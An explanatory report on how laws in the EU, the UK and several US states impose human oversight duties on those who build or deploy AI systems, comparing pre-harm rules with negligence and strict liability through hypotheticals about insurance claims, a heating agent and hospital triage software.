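# Human oversight duties for owners of AI products: how they are drafted and enforced, and whether they work

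## What a human oversight duty is and who owes it

A human oversight duty is a legal obligation to have people supervise an AI system and to give them the power to correct or stop it. Such duties appear in European data protection law, in the EU's product rules for AI, in British and American statutes on automated decisions, and in several US state bills that would impose one on nearly anyone who runs an AI system. They differ widely in what they require and who must comply.

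Suppose a health insurer licenses software that reads claims and recommends whether to pay them. A patient recovering from a stroke asks for three more weeks in a rehabilitation clinic. The software recommends denial. An employee of the insurer opens the file, sees the recommendation, clicks to accept it and opens the next file. The patient goes home, falls and breaks a hip.

Lawmakers could impose duties on each party. The insurer might have to employ people who know enough to disagree with the software, give them time to do it, and reopen a case when the patient complains. The software maker might have to build a screen that shows the reasons for a recommendation and warns of the conditions in which the software performs badly. The law could require the employee to have a medical licence, or require nothing of the employee and treat the click as the insurer's own act. Lawmakers could also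 leave all these arrangements to the companies and make someone pay for the harm to the patient.

### Where the human stands

Engineers and lawyers often describe oversight in terms of a loop. A human in the loop approves each output before it takes effect, as the insurer's employee does. A human on the loop watches a system act by itself and can intervene. For instance, the insurer's software might settle claims automatically while a supervisor follows the denial rate on a dashboard and can halt the process. A third arrangement is review after a complaint, in which a reviewer looks at a decision only if the person it affects objects.

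Each arrangement catches different errors and costs a different amount. With a human in the loop, the insurer pays someone to review every claim, including the thousands that no one would dispute. A supervisor on the loop costs far less and may notice that denials for stroke patients have doubled, but will probably miss a single wrong denial. Complaint review focuses effort on cases where somebody suspects a mistake. But the patient has to know there is something to contest and be well enough to contest it, and by then the denial has usually taken effect.

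Statutes rarely use terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop". The main oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, *Article 14*, requires companies that put high-risk systems on the market to design them so that overseers can understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. These requirements suit a person either in the loop or on it, and the right measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift that requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

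### Automation bias

All of these arrangements rely on a human who will sometimes disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It leads people to act on bad recommendations and to overlook problems the system didn't flag. This bias need not come from laziness. If the claims software is right 95 times in 100, an employee who always agrees with it will also be right 95 times, with much less work, and may never have to justify a decision to a manager. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of bias, because a careful reviewer would also approve most of the recommendations. How the employee handles the five wrong recommendations matters more. A reviewer can also make the opposite error, called a false override, by replacing a correct output with a wrong one.

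Article 14 names automation bias, but the related duty is modest. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, but awareness does not necessarily prevent it.

### Three choices for the drafter

Anyone drafting an oversight duty has to decide who owes it, which systems it covers and what counts as performing it. These choices are largely independent, so a law can cover nearly every AI system and require very little, or cover only a handful and prescribe the reviewer's training.

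The broadest answer to who owes the duty is the owner. The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 1746* would have applied that word to anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" an AI system. The insurer and the software maker would both have been owners, and on a literal reading the employee might have been one too. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for Ohio's Legislative Service Commission, summarises a bill that likewise puts safety obligations on owners, developers and manufacturers together.

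EU law divides oversight duties between the provider, who develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. The provider handles the design. Under *Article 26* in the European Commission's text, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. This division reflects what each company can do. An insurer that uses AI software, for example, controls how many files an employee must clear in a day, but only the software maker can add a stop button.

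Other laws reserve the decision for a professional. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and a 2025 Illinois statute leaves therapeutic decisions to licensed therapists. Outside professional rules like these, the employee using the system seldom owes an oversight duty personally; the employer usually owes it and carries it out through its employees.

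The choice of systems comes down to a scope threshold, the test that decides what the duty covers. Drafters have tried at least four kinds:

- The EU's AI Act works from lists of high-risk products and uses.
- The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* works from the decision. It covers technology that materially influences a consequential decision, meaning one about a person's access to such things as work, housing, credit, insurance or health care.
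- European data protection law works from the degree of automation, and its main safeguards apply when no human takes a real part in the decision.
- The Missouri bill worked from foreseeable effects. It would have reached any system whose outputs "could reasonably be expected to impact human welfare, property, or public safety".

Exemptions can matter as much as the test. Colorado's act lists insurance claims as a covered subject, but it treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to the state's separate statute on insurance algorithms. Most of the act also does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. The stroke patient would therefore get little help from the act.

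Laws and bills differ on what counts as performing the duty. The Missouri bill asked for "proper oversight and control measures" without listing any. Colorado's drafters were more specific and required, among other conditions, a reviewer who "does not default to the system output". The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets people obtain human intervention and contest a significant decision about them, but these particular safeguards apply only if the decision was made without "meaningful human involvement". The patient could therefore lose them if the employee's click counts as meaningful involvement, which gives the insurer a reason to argue that it does.

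The British act does not define "meaningful", though it says to consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can settle particular cases by regulation. The same section sets a lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The opportunity is enough even if nobody uses it.

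A vague standard can apply to both a hospital and a warehouse robot, but an insurer may not learn what "proper" means until a court rules. With a detailed standard, the insurer knows earlier what is required, but it can meet some of the requirements on paper, with training certificates and completed logs, while its employee keeps approving the AI's outputs without checking them.

### Rules before harm and liability after it

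Some oversight duties, including those in the EU and Colorado, apply before anyone gets hurt. A regulator can act if the insurer has assigned no trained overseer, even if every denial so far was correct. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the patient gains no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company will usually get sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

Liability works from the other end. Nobody inspects the insurer in advance, but a person who suffers harm can claim compensation, and the prospect of paying gives the insurer a reason to take care. In common-law countries the usual basis is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A claimant has to prove four elements:

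1. Duty: the insurer owed the patient reasonable care in handling the claim.
2. Breach: the insurer fell short of that care, for example by letting an employee approve denials without reading the medical file.
3. Causation: the breach produced the harm. Had the employee read the file, the insurer would have paid for the clinic, and the patient would not have fallen at home. The harm must also be close enough to the breach for the law to attribute it to the insurer.
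4. Damage: the patient suffered a loss that the law recognises, here the broken hip and its costs.

Missing any one of them defeats the claim. Causation is likely to be the hard part in oversight cases, because a careful reviewer might have looked at the same file and denied the same claim, in which case the careless click changed nothing. Under the Missouri bill, a failure to supervise adequately "may constitute negligence". That wording would have helped a claimant with duty and breach, but on its natural reading it left causation and damage to prove. (Many American patients in this position would in fact sue under the insurance contract, or under the federal statute on employer health plans. Negligence is the simpler illustration, and the one that matters for the state bills.)

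A legislature can use both methods at once. Courts in many US states treat the violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, or even as conclusive proof that the defendant breached its duty of care. But in Colorado, a company that fully complies with the new act can still be liable under other laws.

### From 1978 to December 2026

The oldest of these duties come from data protection law. France's 1978 law barred administrative and private decisions based solely on an automated profile of a person. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended a similar idea across the member states, as a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and keeps the right in Article 22.

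The AI Act took a different approach, drawn from product safety law, which requires the manufacturer to build in the safeguard before sale. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its oversight duties do not yet apply. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the regulation moved the start date for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. In the recitals to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council of the EU blamed the delay on the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement bodies. A system in a listed use that reaches the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies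 it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

A separate proposal would amend the GDPR. The digital rights network EDRi believed the original version would have weakened Article 22, but it also reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped that change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament are the next step, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Article 22 remains in force in the meantime. Britain has already replaced its own version of the article, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

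American legislatures took up the subject later and have changed course more often. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 and repealed it weeks before it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). A narrower replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

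Missouri's first owner-duty bill failed in May 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025). Its successor, House Bill 1746, won a 9–0 committee vote in March 2026 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2026) but went no further. Another AI bill passed the state Senate on 6 May, but a House committee voted against it six days later (FastDemocracy, *Creates new provisions relating to artificial intelligence*). The session ended without any AI guardrails, according to the Missouri radio station KXCV (2026). Ohio's bill has not left its first House committee (Ohio Senate, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*). It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before its term ends this month.

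| Instrument | Who owes the duty | Oversight it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Organisation making the decision | Human intervention in solely automated decisions | In force since 2018; wider GDPR amendments under negotiation |
| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, section 80 (UK) | Organisation making the decision | Human intervention where no human was meaningfully involved | In force |
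| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurers and health plans | Clinician decides on medical necessity | In force since 2025 |
| Therapy statute (Illinois) | Licensed therapists and those offering therapy | Therapist makes therapeutic decisions | In force since 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (EU) | Providers and deployers | Design for oversight; competent overseers | Enacted, not yet applicable: December 2027 and August 2028 |
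| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Deployers, with information from developers | Human review after an adverse decision | Enacted, not yet applicable: 1 January 2027 |
| SB 24-205 (Colorado) | Deployers and developers | Human review on appeal, among other duties | Repealed before it took effect |
| HB 469 (Ohio) | Owners | General oversight | Pending in a House committee |
| HB 1746 (Missouri, 2026) | Owners | "Proper oversight" | Failed |
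| HB 1462 (Missouri, 2025) | Owners | General oversight | Failed |

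## The case for a broad duty on owners, backed by liability

The broadest oversight duties in the United States come from a group of nearly identical state bills. Missouri's earliest, *House Bill No. 1462* from 2025, is three pages long. Its opening clauses would have barred AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. The rest covers who must supervise an AI system and who pays when it causes harm.

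For the 2026 session, Missouri legislators filed at least four more bills under the same title, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. Representative Miller's House Bill 1746, which reached the Missouri House in December 2025, repeats the earlier text almost word for word. Representative Amato, who sponsored the 2025 bill, filed a similar one, *HB 1769*. In the Senate, Senator Nicola introduced *Senate Bill No. 1474* and Senator Moon introduced *Senate Bill No. 859*.

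Ohio's version is Representative Thad Claggett's September 2025 bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. Its text is similar to that of the 2025 Missouri bill. Strohacker pointed out that the Ohio bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, which is also true of the Missouri bill.

### One burst pipe, clause by clause

Suppose a property manager in Missouri runs an apartment building for a landlord. The manager uses an AI agent, software that carries out tasks by itself, to control the heating and cut the bills. In January a tenant goes away for a week. The agent classifies the apartment as vacant because its electricity use is low, and turns off the heat. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins the furniture of the family downstairs.

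Under the original wording of these bills, the manager is an owner because it deploys and operates the agent, and the software company is an owner because it created the agent. The landlord may also be an owner if it can order the manager to switch the agent off. All of them would owe proper oversight if the agent met the bills' test of foreseeable effects. Heating in January is an easy case under that test, though borderline cases raise hard questions.

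The bills don't list specific oversight measures. For the manager, proper oversight might mean a minimum temperature that the agent cannot change, and an alarm that wakes somebody when an apartment gets too cold. Nobody would have to approve each thermostat adjustment. If the manager had neither safeguard, the family could argue that the manager failed to provide adequate supervision, which under the bills "may constitute negligence". The family would still have to prove causation. If the boiler had failed that night anyway, the manager might be at fault for the missing alarm even though its absence didn't cause the flood.

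A separate clause, which is much harder to interpret, makes the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI" responsible for "any direct or indirect harm", whether that person used the system as intended or misused it. The clause does not mention fault. Read literally, it would make the manager pay even if it had installed the alarm, set the minimum temperature and kept someone on call all night. This is strict liability, which means the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless.

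But under strict liability the family would win without discussing the alarm, so if the drafters wanted that, it is odd that they also wrote an oversight clause about negligence. A more modest reading, which fits the rest of the bill better, is that the responsibility clause requires courts to look for a responsible person or company and leaves the ordinary rules on fault in place. The text is ambiguous, though, and a great deal of money depends on which reading is right. This ambiguity is probably the most serious flaw in the original drafting.

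The software company gets more protection. It would be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. An agent that treats low electricity use as proof of vacancy, and never checks the weather, might well have a defective design. If the manager had disabled the company's built-in temperature limit, that misuse alone would not make the company liable. But the company, as a creator, also counts as an owner and owes the general oversight duty. The bills do not specify how it should supervise an agent in thousands of buildings that it does not manage. EU law avoids much of this confusion by giving providers and deployers separate duties.

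The remaining clauses mostly close off ways of escaping responsibility:

- **Blaming the AI.** An AI system cannot bear fault, and any attempt to shift blame "solely" onto it is void. The manager could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the software was defective, because that puts the blame on a company.
- **Reassuring labels.** Calling a system "aligned", "ethically trained" or "value locked" excuses nothing. Owners must also demonstrate safety features that match the potential harm. This could help the family considerably, since an injured person normally has to prove carelessness, and the word "demonstrating" suggests that the manager might have to prove care.
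- **Empty companies.** Normally a company's debts are its own, and its parent and shareholders don't have to pay them. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and ignore this separation in exceptional cases. The bills would let them do so after significant harm if, for example, someone had deliberately left an AI subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.
- **Incident reports.** After a death, a significant injury or major property damage, owners or developers must promptly notify "the relevant authorities". The bills do not name the authorities, set a deadline or provide a penalty, so the manager might reasonably wonder whom to call.

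### Why supporters want a general duty

The sponsors mainly argue that someone must answer for harm. Nicola promised that under Missouri law nobody could claim "It's the machine's fault" or escape liability by citing a system's complexity, Government Technology reported. In Ohio, Claggett told News From The States that courts should hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Claggett's reasons include the religious belief that people are made in the image of God and software is not, however well it imitates them.

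Witnesses made similar arguments in their statements on House Bill 1746, collected in the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2026). Byron Keelin, president of the Freedom Principle, saw the bill as a defence of human dignity and wanted to stop companies from using corporate structures to avoid accountability. Elizabeth Kayser, an attorney and talk-show host, wanted the developer and deployer to be liable, with no immunity for AI. Another supporter worried about "scapegoating", in which a company blames a machine for choices the company made.

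This worry has a practical basis, because the family downstairs doesn't know who wrote the agent, who configured it or who last changed its settings. The manager can blame the software company, the software company can blame the manager's settings, and both can claim that nobody told the agent to do what it did. A duty on owners gives the family a defendant it can find. The manager can then pursue the software company, since it has a contract with the company and knows the product.

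The other argument for a general duty is that it doesn't need amending whenever someone invents a new dangerous use of AI, as a law that lists dangerous uses does. Supporters thought that AI was spreading faster than people's understanding of its dangers, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, a summary that includes the committee testimony. Colorado's act covers decisions about access to housing, but probably not a decision to turn off a radiator. The owner bills would have covered the radiator decision even if no one had anticipated it.

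Negligence law already works this way for most other activities. Courts apply the same standard of reasonable care to stairs, trucks and elevators, and work out what it requires in each case. A well-known formula, which Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Failing to take the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

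where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose the alarm and a person to answer it cost $300 per apartment each winter, and without them there is a 2% chance of a burst pipe that does $40,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.02 × $40,000 = $800, so a reasonable manager would pay for the alarm. (For simplicity, this assumes that the alarm always works.) If a better agent cuts the chance to 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $200, and the manager could reasonably do without the alarm. The required level of supervision falls as the technology improves and rises if someone gives the agent control of something more dangerous, so the legislature doesn't have to update it.

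Courts seldom do this arithmetic because they rarely have the figures, which is the argument's weak point. In written testimony against House Bill 1746, Sarah Berry complained that phrases such as "proper oversight" had no objective benchmark and invited arbitrary enforcement. Berry also argued that existing law already makes people liable for their AI systems. Even Riley McEvoy, who supported the bill, found it "very broad".

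Ordinary negligence has no fixed benchmark either, and courts have long managed with it. But they have generations of cases about stairs to draw on, and few about how closely a property manager should watch an AI agent that controls the heating. The general duty's adaptability is a real advantage, but early defendants would bear much of the cost of establishing what the duty requires.

### How the duty disappeared from Senate Bill 1012

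The owner-duty bill that got furthest was another of Nicola's, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1012*. It originally dealt only with political advertisements and deepfakes, but at a hearing on 9 February 2026, Nicola merged the text of Senate Bill 1474 into it. The oversight clause then went through two major changes in less than three months.

| Version of the text | Oversight by owners | Consequence of poor oversight |
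|---|---|---|
| SB 1012 as introduced, December 2025 | None | None |
| SB 1474, the source of the merged text | "Proper oversight and control measures" | May constitute negligence |
| SB 1012, committee substitute, February 2026 | "Reasonable and documented" oversight, in line with industry or professional standards and proportionate to foreseeable risks | May constitute negligence |
| SB 1012 as the Senate passed it, May 2026 | No general duty in the official summary | No new or expanded civil liability under the act's AI responsibility section |

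The Missouri Senate's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate Bill No. 1012* answered several complaints about vagueness. The word "reasonable" tied the duty to a standard that courts know. "Documented" meant that an owner had to keep records, which a family suing the owner could demand. An owner also had to meet industry standards and match its oversight to the risk. Requiring both matters because an industry's habits can be poor. If every property manager in Missouri let AI agents run the heating without an alarm, a manager could call that normal practice but would still have to explain why it was proportionate to the risk of frozen pipes.

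The substitute also extended the duty to operators, those who directly use, run or supervise a system. It narrowed the definition of AI to systems that, among other things, act autonomously and materially influence real-world decisions or actions. Incident reports would go to the attorney general and would cover events that created a substantial risk of serious harm as well as those that caused it, so the manager might have had to file a report even if the tenant had come home early and found ice on the pipes.

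Other changes made the bill more alarming for business. The substitute defined a "stakeholder" as anyone with "a vested interest in the system", and the veil-piercing clause reached "key stakeholders" without explaining what made a stakeholder "key". An investor or lender could have worried about being one, although the clause required some misconduct, such as using a corporate structure to obscure liability.

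Nicola offered a further rewrite on the Senate floor in March and withdrew it on 30 April. The Missouri Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (2026) records that the senators adopted a second substitute the same day. The official summary of this version, in the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2026), lists no general duty on owners to supervise their systems and no incident reporting. The provisions under its oversight heading cover contract terms that blame an AI, the liability of end users, reassuring labels and misuse of corporate protections. The owner's oversight clause therefore appears to have been dropped.

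The bill did impose some specific duties, requiring companies to tell consumers, clients and patients when they were dealing with an AI system, and licensed professionals to keep final authority over decisions within their practice. But the section also ruled out any reading that would "create or expand civil liability", so the family downstairs would have had to rely on Missouri's existing negligence law. The bill might have stopped the manager from using a contract that assigned all responsibility to the agent, although few property managers are likely to have such a contract.

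The House Committee on Emerging Issues held its hearing on 12 May, six days after the Senate vote, and rejected the bill unanimously. At the hearing, Nicola defended the bill as a way of "keeping powerful tools under human control", the Columbia Missourian reported. Camellia Peterson of Americans for Prosperity, a group that campaigns for limited government, objected to the bill's breadth and unrelated mandates. Jared Hankinson of the Missouri Chamber of Commerce and Industry complained of drafting errors.

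They had a point about the collection, since the bill now also regulated companion chatbots and political advertising, and a Senate floor amendment prohibited AI systems from identifying themselves as male or female. The committee's vote is poor evidence about the owner's oversight duty, because that duty seems to have been dropped before the vote and there were plenty of other reasons to dislike the bill.

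### The version tied to NIST

The same committee had supported an oversight duty earlier in the year, when it combined House Bills 1746 and 1769 into a substitute and approved it 10–0. That vote came before the 9–0 vote that LegiScan recorded in March.

The Missouri House of Representatives' *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* kept the phrase "proper oversight and control measures" and let companies prove they had complied by following Missouri standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. Where Missouri had no standards, companies could follow the latest version of the framework instead.

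NIST published the framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It groups risk management under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Following it, the property manager could name someone responsible for the heating agent, record which apartments it controls, test how it behaves in cold weather and then install the alarm. The framework is much more informative than the word "proper", and a small company could start with it instead of writing its own.

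However, the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. It sets no minimum temperature and was never designed as a pass-or-fail test. One manager might install the alarm, while another might write down the risk of frozen pipes, judge it acceptable and do nothing more. Both could claim to have followed the framework, and the substitute gives a court little help in telling them apart.

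A developer or deployer that followed the standards would escape criminal liability and punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish), even in cases of gross negligence. The family could still seek compensation for its furniture, but it isn't clear how often it would succeed, because following the framework would count as proper oversight. Yet the protection from punitive damages makes sense only if a company can follow the standards and still be negligent. The drafters may have been thinking of a manager who has excellent procedures but whose employee ignores an alarm.

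The substitute dropped veil piercing. It also replaced "owner" with "deployer" but kept the old definition, so a deployer was still anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates an AI system. The committee's new definition of "developer" excluded people who release AI systems free of charge under an approved open-source licence. But those people still create AI systems, so on a literal reading they would have been deployers and owed the duty anyway.

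One sentence seems to be a mistake. It provides that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer", when the committee presumably meant to protect the deployer from the developer's wrongdoing. As written, the sentence could have given software companies a defence based on their own misconduct.

With corrections, this was probably the most workable version of the general duty in either state. It never reached a vote of the full House, and the reason is uncertain. Ungovr, a website that tracks state law, attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal money for rural broadband, but the voting records don't include reasons. Ohio's bill, still in committee, has attracted less support and changed less. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, a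 committee held three hearings in October and November 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI spoke in favour of the bill, and the technology trade group TechNet spoke against it.

### How well the industry's objections hold up

Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, made the most detailed case against the Senate bill in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (Bos, 2026). Bos submitted this testimony to the House committee on the day it rejected the bill. The main objection was that the bill would expose companies to unlimited damages for harm they could not foresee, control or prevent.

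This charge has force against the original wording, because the responsibility clause has no cap, covers "indirect" harm and does not mention foreseeability. A cautious lawyer would have to warn the property manager that it might be strictly liable for whatever the agent did. The charge is much weaker against the text that the Senate passed, because a section that creates no new civil liability can't straightforwardly create unlimited liability.

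Bos also worried about emergent behaviour, meaning things an AI system does that nobody specifically programmed. This objection is weaker than it seems, because negligence law generally requires only that a defendant could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, not every step that led to it. The manager could not have predicted that the agent would mistake a holiday for a vacancy, but it could easily have predicted that software in charge of the heating might leave an apartment too cold. An alarm works whatever the agent's reasoning was. If an agent is known to behave unpredictably, that is a reason to supervise it more closely.

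Some harms are unforeseeable, and if the bills are read as requiring negligence, the owner would usually not have to pay for them. The committee substitute provided that nobody could avoid liability by blaming a system's emergent behaviour alone, but it did not automatically make an unexpected harm negligence.

Companies that invested in safety could still get credit for it under the bill. Bos argued that they would not, because the bill ignored claims of ethical training, but the clause only stops a company from using such a label as an excuse. A software company that tested its agent in freezing weather could present the tests in court to help show that it had taken care, while a company that did nothing except label its product "aligned" would have no such evidence. The committee substitute expressly asked for documented testing.

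Bos also described the bill as a ban on contractual limits to liability. The official summary and the committee substitute support a much narrower reading, in which the bill would void only terms that place responsibility exclusively on an AI system. A software company and a property manager could still agree which of them would bear a loss, and buy insurance for it.

Bos had a stronger point about the definition of a developer. In the committee substitute, the term includes anyone who materially alters a system in a way that changes its "risk profile". Safety updates are meant to change the risk profile, so a contractor that adds a temperature limit to the heating agent might become its developer. The contractor would not automatically be liable for everything that followed, because a developer still had to be negligent or supply something defective. Even so, a sensible drafter would exempt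 changes that only make a system safer.

The treatment of AI as a product is confusing for a different reason. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which matters because product liability can apply without proof of carelessness. The Senate's text classified AI systems as products but said this created no new liability. The classification would seem to contradict that statement if it changed the outcome of a case, and it was pointless if it never did. Bos called the provision "fatal to the bill", which is too strong, but the family and the software company could have spent a long time arguing about what it meant.

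The objection to the timetable was fair, because the main section would have taken effect on 28 August 2026, less than four months after the Senate vote. The House substitute had handled this better by allowing a delay until March 2027 for companies that adopted a compliance policy and showed a plan to carry it out.

### Liability without proof of poor oversight

Proposed national rules and model laws focus on the companies that build the most powerful AI models. In September 2026, US senators were considering a duty of care for AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles the "demonstrating" clause in the Missouri bills, but a federal official could ask for proof before anyone was hurt. A House Democrat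 has floated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Two model bills for state legislatures give oversight different roles in a lawsuit. One, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, would treat the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer. Courts would consider human control mechanisms, along with safety protocols and testing, when deciding whether the model was defective. Developers, distributors and deployers could each be liable for the whole loss, and would then divide it among themselves according to how much each had contributed to it. A developer could not pass its liability to a business customer by contract.

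The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a strict liability bill for catastrophic harm. Victims could recover from the developer without proving negligence, a defect or a lack of human control, so the developer would have to pay even if its oversight had been excellent.

That rule gives the developer a financial reason to find out whether oversight works. Employing human supervisors saves the developer money if they prevent disasters, but if they only sign forms, it would do better to spend the money on other safeguards. No judge would have to decide whether the supervision was "proper". Under the negligence reading of the Missouri bills, by contrast, an owner can benefit from supervision that looks careful in court even if it prevents little harm.

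Strict liability is a weaker deterrent when a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, because the developer couldn't pay for all of it. It can also make a careful company pay for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. A negligence rule is easier to apply to a burst pipe, where the loss is modest and the useful precautions are well known, because courts regularly decide questions such as whether the manager should have had an alarm.

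## The case for building oversight into high-risk products

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties before a high-risk product goes on sale, whereas in a negligence suit a court decides after an accident what supervision the owner should have provided. Under the Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer must supply people who are able to do so. Product safety law has long taken the same approach to dangerous machines. The manufacturer fits an emergency stop, and the factory trains its workers to use it.

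Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks the patients waiting in its emergency department. A 58-year-old woman arrives with nausea and an aching jaw, and the software puts her nineteenth in the queue. The triage nurse suspects a heart attack but has about forty seconds per patient, and hospital policy allows only a physician to change the order. The nurse moves on, and an hour later the woman collapses in the waiting room.

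Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the provider and the hospital would both have oversight duties once the rules apply. The nurse's involvement would not take the software off that list, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

### What the provider must build

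Article 14(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Much of the argument about the article is over what "effectively" means.

Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. A provider therefore shouldn't sell software that regularly misses heart attacks and rely on nurses to catch them.

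The third paragraph allows two kinds of oversight measures. The provider can build a measure into the product where technically feasible, such as an alert when a waiting patient's pulse changes sharply, or specify one for the deployer to carry out, such as having a senior nurse reread the bottom of the list every half hour. The provider may use either or both, which gives it some room to pass work to the hospital through the instruction manual.

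The fourth paragraph lists what the product must enable an overseer to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". For the triage nurse, that would mean being able to:

- understand the software's abilities and limits and spot malfunctions, for example by knowing that it under-ranks heart attacks without chest pain, or noticing that a blood-pressure reading has frozen
- remain aware of automation bias
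- interpret the output, and so tell whether "19" means that the woman is in little danger or that the software had too little data to judge
- ignore, override or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the software at all
- stop the system safely, which in triage presumably means keeping a list that nurses can reorder by hand, because a blank screen in a full waiting room would be dangerous

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match, and it is the only part of the article that sets a number of reviewers. They must do so "separately", which makes a large difference. If each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, both will accept the same false match one time in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and follows it, the rate stays at one in ten.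 Two people who both trust the software too much will also share many of their mistakes, so the real rate probably lies somewhere in between.

### What the hospital must add

Article 26, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign capable overseers and give them the "necessary support". The hospital remains free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. It can therefore decide which nurse rereads the list, but that freedom is hard to read as permission to skip the rereading.

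The hospital must also monitor the system as a whole. If it has reason to think that the software could endanger patients even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly tell the provider and the regulator. It must report any serious incident immediately, first to the provider. It must also tell patients that AI is helping to rank them, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Depending on what the software records, those logs could show whether a nurse spent two seconds or thirty seconds on a ranking.

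### Who is in breach

The hospital falls short most clearly on authority, because it told the nurses to watch the queue but forbade them to change it. The hospital might reply that its real overseer is the physician on duty, who can change the order. That arrangement would look fine on an organisational chart, and deployers often treat such a chart as sufficient evidence, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But if the physician is busy in another room and never sees the list, nobody with authority is overseeing the software.

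Lack of time is a harder question because Article 26 does not mention workload. A court could reasonably count time as part of the "necessary support", since training and authority are of little use to someone with forty seconds per patient. The hospital would argue that staffing falls within its freedom to organise its own resources.

Whether the provider is also in breach depends on the product and its manual:

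| Facts | Provider | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Any nurse can override with one tap, and the manual tells hospitals to allow this | Probably compliant | In breach for withholding authority and ignoring the instructions |
| The provider built the override so that it works only from a physician's account | Probably in breach if it sold the product for use by nurses | Also in breach if it relied on nurses as overseers |
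| The manual assumes three minutes per patient, and the provider knew that emergency departments rarely have them | Arguably in breach, because rushed use was foreseeable | Probably in breach if support includes time |
| The provider knew that the software under-ranks heart attacks without chest pain and left this out of the manual | In breach | Still in breach over authority |

Under the Act, each party has its own duty, so both can be in breach at once, and the hospital's failure would not excuse a badly designed override.

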